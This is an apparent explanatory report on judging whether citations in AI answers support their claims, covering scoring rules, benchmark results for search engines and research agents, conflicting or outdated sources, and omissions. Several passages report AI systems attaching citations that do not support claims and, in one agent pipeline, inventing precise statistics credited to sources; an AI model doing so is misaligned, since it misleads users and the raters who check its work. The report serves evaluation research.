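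A likely mechanism is that the model writes a claim from memory and then attaches a document that seems to match. Wallat and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, found that up to 57% of citations in answers from systems with retrieval were added this way. Search makes it easier to find such a document, whether or not it contains the claim.

Raters who check citations seem likely to miss unsupportive ones more often than invented ones, because a search can expose an invented title, while an unsupportive source has to be read. Raters who open no sources will miss both kinds. No study here directly tests this difference. In the Illinois case, the opposing lawyers first reported the nonexistent case and later identified fourteen places where cited cases did not support the argument. That fits the pattern, but one example is weak evidence.

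Researchers could settle the question by adapting the method Huang and colleagues used for false claims. They could plant invented citations and citations that don't support their claims among sound ones, give raters the same time to check each, and compare how many of each kind the raters catch.

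## Whether the cited source supports the sentence

After opening a real page, a rater still has to decide whether it supports the sentence citing it, because a page can cover the same subject without supporting the claim. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, explain that search systems often pick documents by similarity of subject. A search based on the claim that a treatment reduces a symptom therefore returns papers that mention both, including papers that found no benefit. Their example is ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry, which planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. A rater who checked only that those papers were about the right reaction would have accepted the citations.

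### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, define support through a test they call "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A sentence s, read at a time t, is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, accept the statement

"According to P, s."

The generic hearer is an imagined ordinary reader with no private knowledge of the writer. The time matters for sentences such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was false in 2010 and is true now.

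If a sentence depends on what came before it, raters first have to work out what it means on its own. Suppose a user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "He was 25 years old." The full statement is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The cited Wikipedia paragraph gives his birth date as February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968. A reader can work out his age from these dates, so the sentence counts as supported even though the paragraph doesn't state it.

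The test is otherwise strict. A sentence fails if the source doesn't support all of it, if its wording misleads, if it omits important context, or if it changes a small detail. Text written by people often fails too. Rashkin and colleagues' raters applied the test to news highlights that journalists had written for their own articles, and only 54% of the understandable highlights passed.

In Rashkin and colleagues' procedure, the rater first reads the answer without the source and says whether all of it is understandable. The form shows the source only if the rater says yes. The researchers found this order crucial, because raters who can see the source may use it to fill gaps in a vague sentence and then judge the filled-in version.

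### Citation recall, precision and F1

Liu and colleagues used this test to compute scores for whole answers. Citation recall measures how much of an answer has adequate citations, and citation precision measures how many of the citations do their job:

recall = (statements that their citations fully support) / (statements that need checking)

precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

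N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their sentence. T_ps is the number that support only part of their sentence, in cases where the sentence's citations together support all of it but none does so alone. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two.

Liu and colleagues hold that every statement about the outside world needs a citation, even "The sky is blue", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempt questions, commands and the system's remarks about itself. A factual sentence without a citation therefore lowers recall but does not change precision. An answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall and very low precision.

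Here is a three-sentence answer with five citations, labelled A to E.

| Sentence | What each cited page supports | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey eases a child's cough at night and costs less than cough syrup. | A, a medical review: the first half. B, a price survey: the second half. | Yes, by A and B together | 2 of 2 |
| Children in one trial took it half an hour before bed. | C, the trial report: everything. D, a beekeepers' page: nothing. | Yes, by C | 1 of 2 |
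| Babies under twelve months should not have it, because of botulism. | E, a leaflet: the risk of botulism, but no age limit. | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 2/3, or 67%. T_fs is 1 (C) and T_ps is 2 (A and B), so precision is 3/5, or 60%. F1 is 63%. Citation E supports part of its sentence but isn't counted in T_ps, because no other citation supplies the missing age.

The rule for partial support can also lower precision when the system adds a better source. Suppose the system adds a sixth citation to the first sentence, a page that supports both halves. A and B then no longer count as partial support, because one source now supports the whole sentence. T_fs rises to 2, T_ps falls to 0, and precision drops to 2/6, or 33%. The scores also give the price of cough syrup the same weight as the warning about babies.

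### Four search engines in early 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023. The queries included real Google searches, questions from Reddit, how-to topics, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four crowd workers judged whether the citations supported the sentences, spending about four minutes on each answer that had citations.

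| | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived utility (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

On average, the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. Raters still found the answers helpful, and they gave the highest utility rating to YouChat, which left most of its statements without adequate citations.

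Recall averaged 63.4% for Google queries with a short factual answer and 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a search finds no page that answers the question directly, the system writes unsupported statements. The products tested date from early 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how the same companies' current products perform.

In the study, precision and perceived utility had a correlation of −0.96, so engines with more accurate citations tended to be rated less helpful. This correlation is based on only four data points, the averages in the table, and the utility ratings differ by only 0.28 of a point from lowest to highest. The averages also cannot show whether, within one engine, the answers people like best have the worst citations.

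Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to copying. Their raters had pasted in the passages that supported each sentence, so the researchers could compare each sentence's wording with its source. On BLEU, which measures shared sequences of words, Bing Chat had the highest overlap with its sources, at 44.1, and perplexity.ai had the lowest, at 22.3. The source almost always supports a copied sentence, but the sentence may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. An engine that departs from its sources has more freedom to write something relevant but is also more likely to write something they don't support.

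Copying probably explains Bing Chat's high precision and low utility. It explains the other engines' results less well, since perplexity.ai copied the least and still had the second-highest precision.

The study's raters judged utility first, on a version of the answer with the citations removed, and only then checked the sources. They could not have marked an answer down for citations they had not seen, so the study is not evidence that people fail to notice bad citations. To test whether users notice them, researchers would have to show people the citations, let them decide whether to open any, and then ask which ones they trust.

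### Medical answers

Language models now do much of the judging. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built SourceCheckup, a system in which GPT-4 splits medical answers into statements and decides whether the cited pages support them. They used it to check five models' answers to 1,200 questions. GPT-4 had written the questions from pages on the Mayo Clinic's site, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions.

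Even GPT-4 with web search left around 30% of its statements unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Across all five models, about 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported. The test was more lenient than Liu and colleagues' because it counted a statement as supported if any source in the answer supported it, even one attached to a different sentence. Adding irrelevant citations also did not lower a model's score.

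Three doctors checked 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4's verdict matched their majority view 88% of the time, more often than the doctors matched each other on average. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can judge whether a source supports a statement, but the doctors were asked whether GPT-4's decision was correct, so its verdict may have swayed them. Also, all 284 pairs came from answers that GPT-4 had written without searching, while the headline result concerns answers written with search.

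### Research agents

Deep research agents make checking citations a bigger task, because one report can contain dozens of them. DeepResearch Bench, the set of 100 research questions on which Rao and colleagues tested links, also measures support. Its software checks whether each cited source backs the claim, then reports citation accuracy and the number of effective citations per task, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Developers need both figures, because an agent could reach perfect accuracy by citing one safe fact. Rasheed and colleagues report that another audit, DeepTRACE, found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across systems.

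In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to research questions from DeepResearch Bench and a second benchmark. For each citation, they scored separately whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. A language model made the last two judgments.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
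|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column measures whether the cited page supports the claim, although Onweller and colleagues call it factual accuracy. A true claim fails if the cited page doesn't contain it. For GPT-5.4, only one of 2,159 link checks failed and over 90% of the pages were on topic, but fewer than half supported the claim. A rater who only glanced at each page would approve nearly all of the citations.

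When the researchers raised the limit on an agent's tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the support check fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The scores for links and topics stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. The agents may also have written longer and more detailed reports when they searched more, which would give each citation more to support. To calibrate the judge, people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its verdicts, and the paper does not report how often they agreed with it.

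*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) examines where the errors arise in three open-source systems whose AI agents pass material to each other. One agent searches, another writes notes on the results, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report.

The method works backwards from an unsupported sentence in the report:

1. Collect everything the last agent received, and look for passages that support the sentence.
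2. If there are none, or they support it only in part, that agent introduced a hallucination.
3. If the passages support the sentence but the agent relied on uncited material or dropped a needed citation, it made a citation error.
4. If the agent passed the material on correctly, repeat the check on the agent that wrote the passage.

A language model, GPT-5 mini, made these judgments on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench.

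| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Sentences can fail a citation check for different reasons. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most failures were citation errors, where the agent had received material that supported the sentence but did not cite it properly. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, the orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. A rater who sees only the finished report cannot tell these cases apart without searching for other evidence.

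Hirsch and colleagues then tested two simple repairs to AI-Q on 50 questions. In the first, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. In the second, they gave it extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. Recall rose from 64.5% to about 70% with either change, and precision rose from 87.6% to 91.0% with the first and 94.1% with the second. The standard errors on recall are three to four points, so some of the recall gain could be due to chance.

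To check the method, two graduate students independently labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed at a kappa of 0.71, and the model's label matched the final human label on 76% of sentences. Each judgment took about ten minutes, more than twice as long as Liu and colleagues' raters took to check a whole answer. The students' task was harder because they also had to identify the type of error, but the difference suggests how long careful checking can take.

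A very low score may also mean that a system rarely cites sources. *DREAM* (2026), another automated evaluation, gave two open-source agents 4.8 and 1.0 for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely linked claims to particular sources. One of them had the best factuality score of the three agents tested. Its readers would have had few citations to check, which is a different problem from misleading citations.

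### Which sentences a citation covers

Raters often disagree because they aren't sure what a citation is meant to support. A citation at the end of a paragraph might apply to the last sentence or to all of them, and studies handle this differently. Liu and colleagues matched each citation to the sentence containing it. Onweller and colleagues also applied it to earlier sentences that had no citation. Wu and colleagues found it too hard to determine which source was meant to support which statement, so they compared every source with every statement.

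These choices can change a score a great deal. Take a paragraph of three factual sentences with one citation, at the end.

| Rule | The page supports only the last sentence | The page supports all three |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Recall 33%, precision 100% | Recall 33%, precision 100% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 33% of claim-citation pairs pass | 100% pass |
| Wu and colleagues | 33% of statements supported | 100% supported |

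The two paragraphs get the same result under the first rule, and the results under the other two do not show that two sentences have no citation of their own. Two raters who are not given a rule could reasonably apply different ones. The 74.5% precision of 2023 and the support rates of 39% to 77% in 2026 do not show that citations have become worse, because the rules, questions, answer lengths and judges all differ.

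### How far a rater may infer

Few sources state a claim in the same words as the answer, so raters have to decide how much reasoning to allow. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of an answer that says the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, citing a page that lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring* (178 minutes), *The Two Towers* (179) and *The Return of the King* (201). The sum is correct, but a rater also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues instruct raters not to make assumptions beyond the text, but people don't always notice when they are using background knowledge.

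Names cause the same difficulty. In one example, an answer says that John Mayer created a charitable fund, while the matching sentence in the source calls the founder only "mayer". Crowd raters accepted the citation, but experts did not. The next sentence of the source mentions "john mayer items" that the charity auctions, which makes it fairly clear who the founder is, but a reader still has to connect the two names.

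The experts were two of the researchers, who judged 50 examples from each of two tasks and discussed them until they agreed. The crowd raters were nine full-time employees trained for this work, and five of them judged each example. For answers to questions, Krippendorff's alpha on whether the source supported the text was 0.76 among the crowd raters and 0.54 between them and the experts. For news summaries, it was 0.69 among the crowd raters and 0.61 with the experts. Most disagreements with the experts involved vague text or evidence, and the crowd tended to be more lenient.

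If Liu and colleagues' crowd workers were lenient in the same way, the true support rates in 2023 were lower than the published ones. Nobody has tested this, and the workers received individual feedback that may have made them stricter.

### Long and inaccessible sources

Finding support is quicker than ruling it out. A rater can stop reading at a supporting passage, but should look through the whole source, including its tables and notes, before recording "no support". Under time pressure, a rater may give up early and reject a sound citation, or trust the opening paragraphs and accept a bad one.

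Even after practice, raters in Rashkin and colleagues' study took an average of 73 seconds to judge an answer against a short passage and 264 seconds to judge a summary against a news article. They agreed least about whether the source supported the text when they judged summaries. The researchers attributed this to the amount of text, and many sources in research reports are much longer than a news article.

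Raters or checking software cannot read some sources. In Rao and colleagues' larger set, sites seemed to block the software on 6.6% to 17.0% of links, depending on the model, and academic publishers accounted for most of the blocked links. A person can usually open such a page but may find only an abstract.

How a study counts inaccessible pages affects its results. Onweller and colleagues recorded a blocked page as a failed link. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, uses a model judge instructed not to treat failure to obtain a source as a factual error, or search snippets as proof. Hirsch and colleagues avoided the problem by judging each sentence against the copy of the page that the AI system had retrieved. Human raters seldom have that copy, so when they can't open a page, they should record that and leave the question of support open. If they can read only the abstract,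 they may be able to confirm a study's main finding, but not a detail from its methods.

### Lost qualifiers

Sentences that are nearly right are the hardest to judge. Suppose a source reads, "In a small trial, honey reduced night-time coughing in children aged two to five," and the AI system writes, "Honey reduces coughing in children." The answer leaves out the trial's size, the time of day and the age range. One rater sees the same finding in fewer words and marks full support, while another notices that the sentence now covers babies and marks partial support or none.

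Rashkin and colleagues' rule on missing context favours the stricter rater, and *CompareDR* likewise instructs its judge to preserve scales, qualifiers and experimental conditions. But every summary leaves something out, so raters need a way to tell which omissions matter. They can put the answer's sentence after "According to this trial" and ask whether the researchers who ran it would object. The researchers would probably accept the omission of "small", but not a claim about children, whom they never studied.

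A sentence that keeps every qualifier can still rest on weak evidence. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats the strength of the evidence, which depends on matters such as the study's design, its date and the people it covered, as a separate question from whether the source supports the sentence. The source above would fully support "In a small trial, honey reduced night-time coughing in children aged two to five", but a parent should want more than one small trial before relying on it.

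## Sources that conflict, are out of date or are wrong

A citation can fully support a false sentence, because the source may be out of date or wrong. An equally credible source may also contradict the cited one. In these cases, a rater's answer depends heavily on the labels available on the form.

### Three claims, three sets of labels

Suppose an AI answer contains these claims, each with one citation:

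- **Fasting:** "Intermittent fasting is an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes." The cited article agrees, but another credible source advises people with diabetes against it.
- **Space station:** "258 people have visited the International Space Station." That was the total in May 2022, when the cited page appeared. By March 2024 it was 279.
- **Dukedom:** "The title of Duke of Châtellerault dates from 1492." The cited Wikipedia table gives that year, but François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title in 1515. He was born in 1492, so an editor may have entered the wrong date.

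The evidence on fasting and the space station comes from examples in *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes the dukedom error.

| Labels on the form | Fasting | Space station | Dukedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported or not supported by the cited source | Supported | Supported | Supported |
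| True, false or not enough evidence | Not enough evidence, unless the rater picks a side | False | False if the rater finds a better source, otherwise true |
| The same three plus "conflicting" | Conflicting | False or conflicting, depending on the instructions | False if the rater can tell which source is wrong, otherwise conflicting |

If raters are asked only whether the source supports each claim, all three claims pass. That is the right result if a developer wants to know whether the AI system reported its sources faithfully, but it doesn't show that two of the claims are false and one is disputed. A strict rater might still reject the space station claim, because the page supports that number only as of May 2022. Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test allows this, since it takes into account when someone reads the sentence.

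The label "not enough evidence" fits the fasting claim poorly because it groups a question that many researchers have studied with questions that nobody has studied. A "conflicting" label separates the two, but Jain and colleagues lost this distinction when they merged that label with another verdict in their analysis.

A form could avoid much of this by asking separately whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim is true. The dukedom claim would then be marked "supported" and "false", which would show that the error came from the source and not from the AI system's misreading of it.

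### Whether the sources really disagree

When sources seem to conflict, they are often about different things. When Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?", the short extracts on Google's results page gave years including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the years referred to different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a car. A rater who read only the extracts would have wrongly recorded a conflict.

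Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) give an example in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* in which one page places coral snakes in Africa and another places them in the southern United States. Both are right, because the name covers Old World and New World species.

Cattan and colleagues suggest treating sources as complementary if one person could reasonably agree with all of them at once. They applied this category and four others to 458 search queries, each with about nine results.

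| How the sources relate | Queries | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answers directly |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combines the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Reports the different views neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Gives the most recent information |
| Misinformation | 5 | Disregards the wrong source |

Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each query independently and discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result. The researchers took queries from datasets known to produce conflicts, so the counts do not show how often each case occurs in ordinary searches. They think misinformation was rare because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. But the annotators labelled misinformation only where sources disagreed, so they would have missed any error that all the results shared.

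The last column gives raters a standard for judging the whole answer. An answer that presents fasting as a proven treatment fails that standard, even though its citation is sound. Recognising which category applies is hard for language models too. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the five models that Cattan and colleagues tested, chose the right category for 65.3% of the queries.

### How AVeriTeC labels conflicting evidence

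*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) describes a dataset of 4,568 real claims from articles by 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators at the company Appen wrote questions about each claim, answered them with evidence from the web, and labelled the claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

The last label covers both legitimate disagreements between sources and true claims that mislead by leaving something out, such as "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed. A developer therefore can't use this label alone to list disputed claims. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), a later competition using the dataset, gave its human evaluators a narrower definition that requires both supporting and refuting evidence.

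The original instructions also cover change over time. If Alice supports industrial subsidies now but used to oppose them, the claim "Alice is a strong supporter of industrial subsidies" can count as conflicting, because it doesn't mention the change. "Alice has always been a strong supporter" is refuted, because it is false for part of the period it covers. Annotators likewise had to label as refuted the claim that Poland has had no terror attacks, because the evidence showed none before 2015 but some afterwards.

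To measure agreement, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second set of annotators repeat the work on 100 claims. Fleiss' kappa was 0.503. They preferred a version called free-marginal kappa, which came to 0.619. This version assumes that guessing would spread verdicts evenly over the four labels, so chance agreement is one in four:

κ = (p_o − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25).

Solving for p_o gives 0.71, so the two sets of verdicts matched on about 71% of claims. Fleiss' kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which is more likely here since most claims in the dataset are refuted.

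Both figures cover all four labels together. Only 6% to 8% of the dataset's claims have the conflicting label, so a typical sample of 100 claims would contain six to eight. That is too few to show whether people can apply this label consistently, and agreement on it could be much lower than 71%.

The procedure probably also removed some of the hardest cases. A second annotator judged each claim from the collected evidence alone, and if the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work. About a quarter of the remaining claims had gone through this second round. The researchers discarded any claim on which the verdicts still differed, which seems especially likely to happen with genuinely disputed claims.

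The researchers' software labelled a claim conflicting whenever it found at least one piece of supporting evidence and one of refuting evidence. Even when given the annotators' evidence, it scored an F1 of only 0.15 on this label, compared with 0.74 on "refuted". It often misclassified background information about a supported claim as evidence against it. Raters who apply the rule mechanically could make the same mistake.

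### Claims that go out of date

In 2023, language models without web search had no information about events after their training. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) measured the problem in *FreshLLMs* with FreshQA, a set of 600 questions. Some answers almost never change, some change over several years, and some change within a year or less. The other questions contain a false assumption. GPT-4 correctly answered at most 15% of the questions about fast-changing facts.

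The researchers' method of maintaining the answers is still useful. They gave each one a next review date and left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. A question could also move to another category. For example, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" contained a false assumption in 2023, but would become an ordinary question if he remarried.

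Vu and colleagues graded each response in two ways. The relaxed grade required a correct main answer but allowed outdated details that did not affect it much. The strict grade required every fact to be correct and current. A response that warned its information might be old could pass the strict grade only if the fact had clearly not changed, so "258 people, as of May 2022" would fail. Two of the researchers independently graded 100 responses and agreed on 99% of the relaxed grades and 96% of the strict ones. These were mostly short responses to questions with one settled answer, so long reports would probably produce more disagreement.

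An outdated source can also produce a correct answer by luck. *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama series in 2020 and was again the most recent winner when Vu and colleagues wrote their paper, so a model that knew only the 2020 result could still name the right programme. A rater who checked the answer but not the date of its source would not notice that the model had relied on outdated information.

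FreshQA remained in use after search became common. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of tests for false statements by language models, includes FreshQA and notes that it is updated more regularly than RealTimeQA, a similar benchmark. *SealQA* (2025) tests a later problem, in which a model can search but finds results that conflict, contain errors or don't help. Even leading models of the time did poorly, and giving them more computation often didn't reliably improve their results.

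### Errors in the source itself

Raters check the claims behind a FActScore against Wikipedia, so errors in Wikipedia can make the score wrong. To see why PerplexityAI's biographies scored lower than expected, Min and colleagues examined 30 of its claims that raters had marked as unsupported. Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong in one case (3.3%), and the raters had made a mistake in three (10%).

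The Wikipedia error concerned the film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala. A table correctly listed one award for his first film as director, but a sentence elsewhere credited him with several and cited a news article that did not support this. In one of the rater errors, the evidence that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* was on the newspaper's page, not on his.

Thirty claims are too few to estimate either rate. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with the result, is about 0.1% to 17% for Wikipedia errors and 2% to 27% for rater errors. The sample also came from a single AI system and included only claims that raters had rejected. If an AI answer repeats a Wikipedia error and the rater finds the matching sentence, the rater marks the claim as supported, so a sample of rejected claims excludes it.

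Semnani and colleagues provide a better estimate of how often Wikipedia contradicts itself. They drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and used an AI system called CLAIRE to search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed that 23 of them contradicted something else on Wikipedia. Those 23 are also 3.3% of the sample, by coincidence, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. The true rate of contradictions is probably higher because CLAIRE can miss some. The 3.3% is not an error rate, because the sampled fact may be the correct one, and a false statement may not be contradicted anywhere else on Wikipedia.

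In a separate collection of 331 contradictions, 54.7% concerned numbers, and 23.0% were differences of a single unit, often in a year. Raters can easily overlook a difference that small or dismiss it as a typo. The contradictions also affect gold labels. In FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia, 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported could have received the opposite verdict if the annotator had used another article.

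Finding the contradicting page seems to be the hard part. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another without it. When working without CLAIRE, they could use search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE. The researchers had chosen articles that they knew contained several contradictions, so the editors had more to find than raters usually would.

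### Several pages with one error

Confirming a claim on a second page helps only if the second page does not depend on the first. Suppose each page has a probability e of giving a wrong date, and the author of the second page copied the first with probability c. If authors who do their own research make mistakes independently, the probability that both pages are wrong is

P = c × e + (1 − c) × e².

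If e, the chance that a page is wrong, is 10%, two independent pages are both wrong 1% of the time. If there is an even chance that one copied the other, both are wrong 5.5% of the time. If one certainly copied the other, both are wrong 10% of the time, so the second page adds no evidence.

The low-quality news sites in Aslett and colleagues' searches, for example, reuse each other's stories. Five genealogy sites that give 1492 for the dukedom would count as one source if they all took the year from Wikipedia.

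AI-written pages make copying harder to recognise. People who copy a sentence often keep its wording, but a language model can repeat an error in new words without citing a source. Another AI system may then cite both the original and the rewritten page as if they were independent. Wan and colleagues warn that large amounts of such text could affect how models judge evidence, but they did not test this. None of the studies described here measured how often several citations in an AI answer trace back to one page.

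A rater can look for signs of copying, such as the same unusual mistake, the same order of facts or a shared reference, but tracing each page to its source is a better check. A page should not count as a second confirmation if it names no source and the rater cannot tell where its information came from.

### How people and models choose between sources

Little research shows how people weigh conflicting sources in AI answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to show users how reliable a chatbot's answer is, participants disagreed about how many sources an answer needs. One wanted "three different places, three different sources", while another trusted sources that people had relied on for years. Three pages that copied the same error would meet the first participant's standard. These stated preferences also may not match how people choose when two sources disagree. *Information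 Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked American users whether chatbots should give more weight to reliable sources, which is also a question about what people want from chatbots, not how they judge sources themselves.

Wan and colleagues tested the choice between conflicting sources directly, but on language models. They gave a model a yes-or-no question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with one web passage supporting each answer, and recorded which answer the model gave. A passage's win rate was the share of its trials in which the model agreed with it. The researchers tried each pair in both orders because the order can affect the result.

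Editing the passages to add scientific references or make the tone more neutral either lowered their win rate or had little effect on it. Adding a line at the top stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate. Among the unedited passages, similarity to the question predicted the win rate for every model except GPT-4. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may choose differently.

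Wan and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which people found web pages more credible when they had references and a neutral tone. The comparison is indirect because they did not give people the same passages. It also does not show that people choose better, since several historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study trusted a poor article partly because of its reference list. Relevance and a list of references do not establish which source is right.

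Models may also fail to become less certain when they see conflicting evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), such evidence tended to lower models' confidence, but the change was usually not statistically significant. A confident AI answer is therefore weak evidence that its sources agree.

### Rules for raters

A project can give its raters rules for these cases in advance. Each rule below solves one problem at some cost.

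| Rule | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a reference date | Facts that change, such as the space station total | Raters may have to ignore later corrections |
| Rank types of source | Weak pages that contradict strong ones | A high-ranking source can still be wrong |
| Require independent sources | Copied errors, such as the dukedom date | More searching, and some true claims have only one source |
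| Allow "unresolved" | Real disagreement, as on fasting | Raters can use it to avoid difficult work |

**Reference dates.** The natural reference date for an AI answer is the day the system produced it, because raters may not see it until months later. Schlichtkrull and colleagues limited their annotators' search tool to pages published before each claim, but Google sometimes estimated a page's date wrongly. The high agreement on FreshQA suggests that people can apply a date-based standard consistently. Neither study compared verdicts with and without a date rule.

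A strict cut-off date for evidence can also preserve an error. If a journal retracts an article a week after the AI system cites it, a rater who excludes later evidence has to accept the claim. Raters can avoid this by recording two verdicts, one for the date of the answer and one for the date of the check, but this takes longer.

**Source rankings.** A ranking of sources might put court records and systematic reviews above news reports, and news reports above personal blogs. Allen and colleagues needed fewer crowd workers to match professionals when the workers saw each article's publisher, which suggests that knowing the source helps. But they did not give the workers a ranking.

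The right order of sources also depends on the claim. A company's website is a good source for its director's name but a poor one for the safety of its products. Schlichtkrull and colleagues flagged sites known for misinformation but did not ban them, because their list could contain mistakes and because showing that a claim came from such a site can be useful evidence. Annotators used flagged sites for 85 answers.

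**Independent sources.** The most relevant test involved an AI agent. *EvoSkill* (2026) describes a method that lets an agent write new instructions for itself after it makes mistakes. On the 111 hardest SealQA questions, the method raised the accuracy of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 from 26.6% to 38.7%. One of the new instructions required the agent to check several sources, consider other meanings of a term and check that its answer was complete. The experiment cannot show which change helped, or whether human raters would benefit.

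The rule works badly for claims that can have only one original source, such as the result of a particular trial. The rater should confirm that result in the trial report and look for other sources only when checking the broader claim that the treatment works.

**"Unresolved" verdicts.** Human raters might judge answers better if the form listed the kinds of conflict that sources can contain. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from an experiment on how models write answers, not how people check them. When Cattan and colleagues told models which kind of conflict the sources contained, the share of responses that handled it appropriately rose by an average of 24 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions with conflicting opinions, the share rose from 36.2% to 87.9%.

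The label needs a condition, or tired raters will use it for any claim they don't want to investigate. Schlichtkrull and colleagues required evidence that documented the conflict, and evaluators in the shared task were asked on the form to copy the text they based their decision on. For the fasting claim, the rater would have to save one credible passage on each side. A rater who can find a credible passage on only one side should keep searching or choose another label.

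## Judging what an answer leaves out

The earlier checks all start from a claim or citation in the answer, but raters looking for omissions have no such starting point. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* that a contradiction can expose a factual error, but nothing in a chatbot's answer alerts a patient to an omitted drug interaction.

### True sentences that add up to bad advice

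Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an AI system what to buy for a sore knee. The system replies that ibuprofen relieves joint pain, that pharmacies sell it without a prescription, and that taking it with food may be easier on the stomach. Each sentence is true and cites a reliable page that supports it. But the answer doesn't mention that taking ibuprofen with warfarin increases the risk of serious bleeding.

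This answer would get full marks for factuality, citation recall and citation precision. Checking its three sentences more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem, unless one of the cited pages mentioned warfarin.

To judge what an answer leaves out, a rater has to work out what a good answer would contain, check whether this one contains it, and decide whether anything missing matters. Checking takes only ordinary reading. The first step takes knowledge of the subject, and the last takes judgment, because any answer leaves out most of what people know about its topic.

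Researchers define an incomplete answer in different ways. DeLucia and colleagues call a medical answer incomplete if an omission could lead a patient to make an unsafe choice or delay treatment too long. Other researchers they cite compare the answer with a reference answer, or check whether it addresses every part of the question. The ibuprofen answer would pass that last test, since the user asked only what to buy.

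### Nuggets and rubrics

A list of required facts turns part of this work into ordinary reading. TREC, a long-running series of search competitions organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls each required fact a nugget. Its 2024 competition on answers written from retrieved documents used nuggets as follows:

1. A person or a language model lists the nuggets for a question, each about seven or eight words long.
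2. Each nugget gets the label "vital" or "okay", which means useful but not essential.
3. A person or a model compares each answer with the list and marks every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported.
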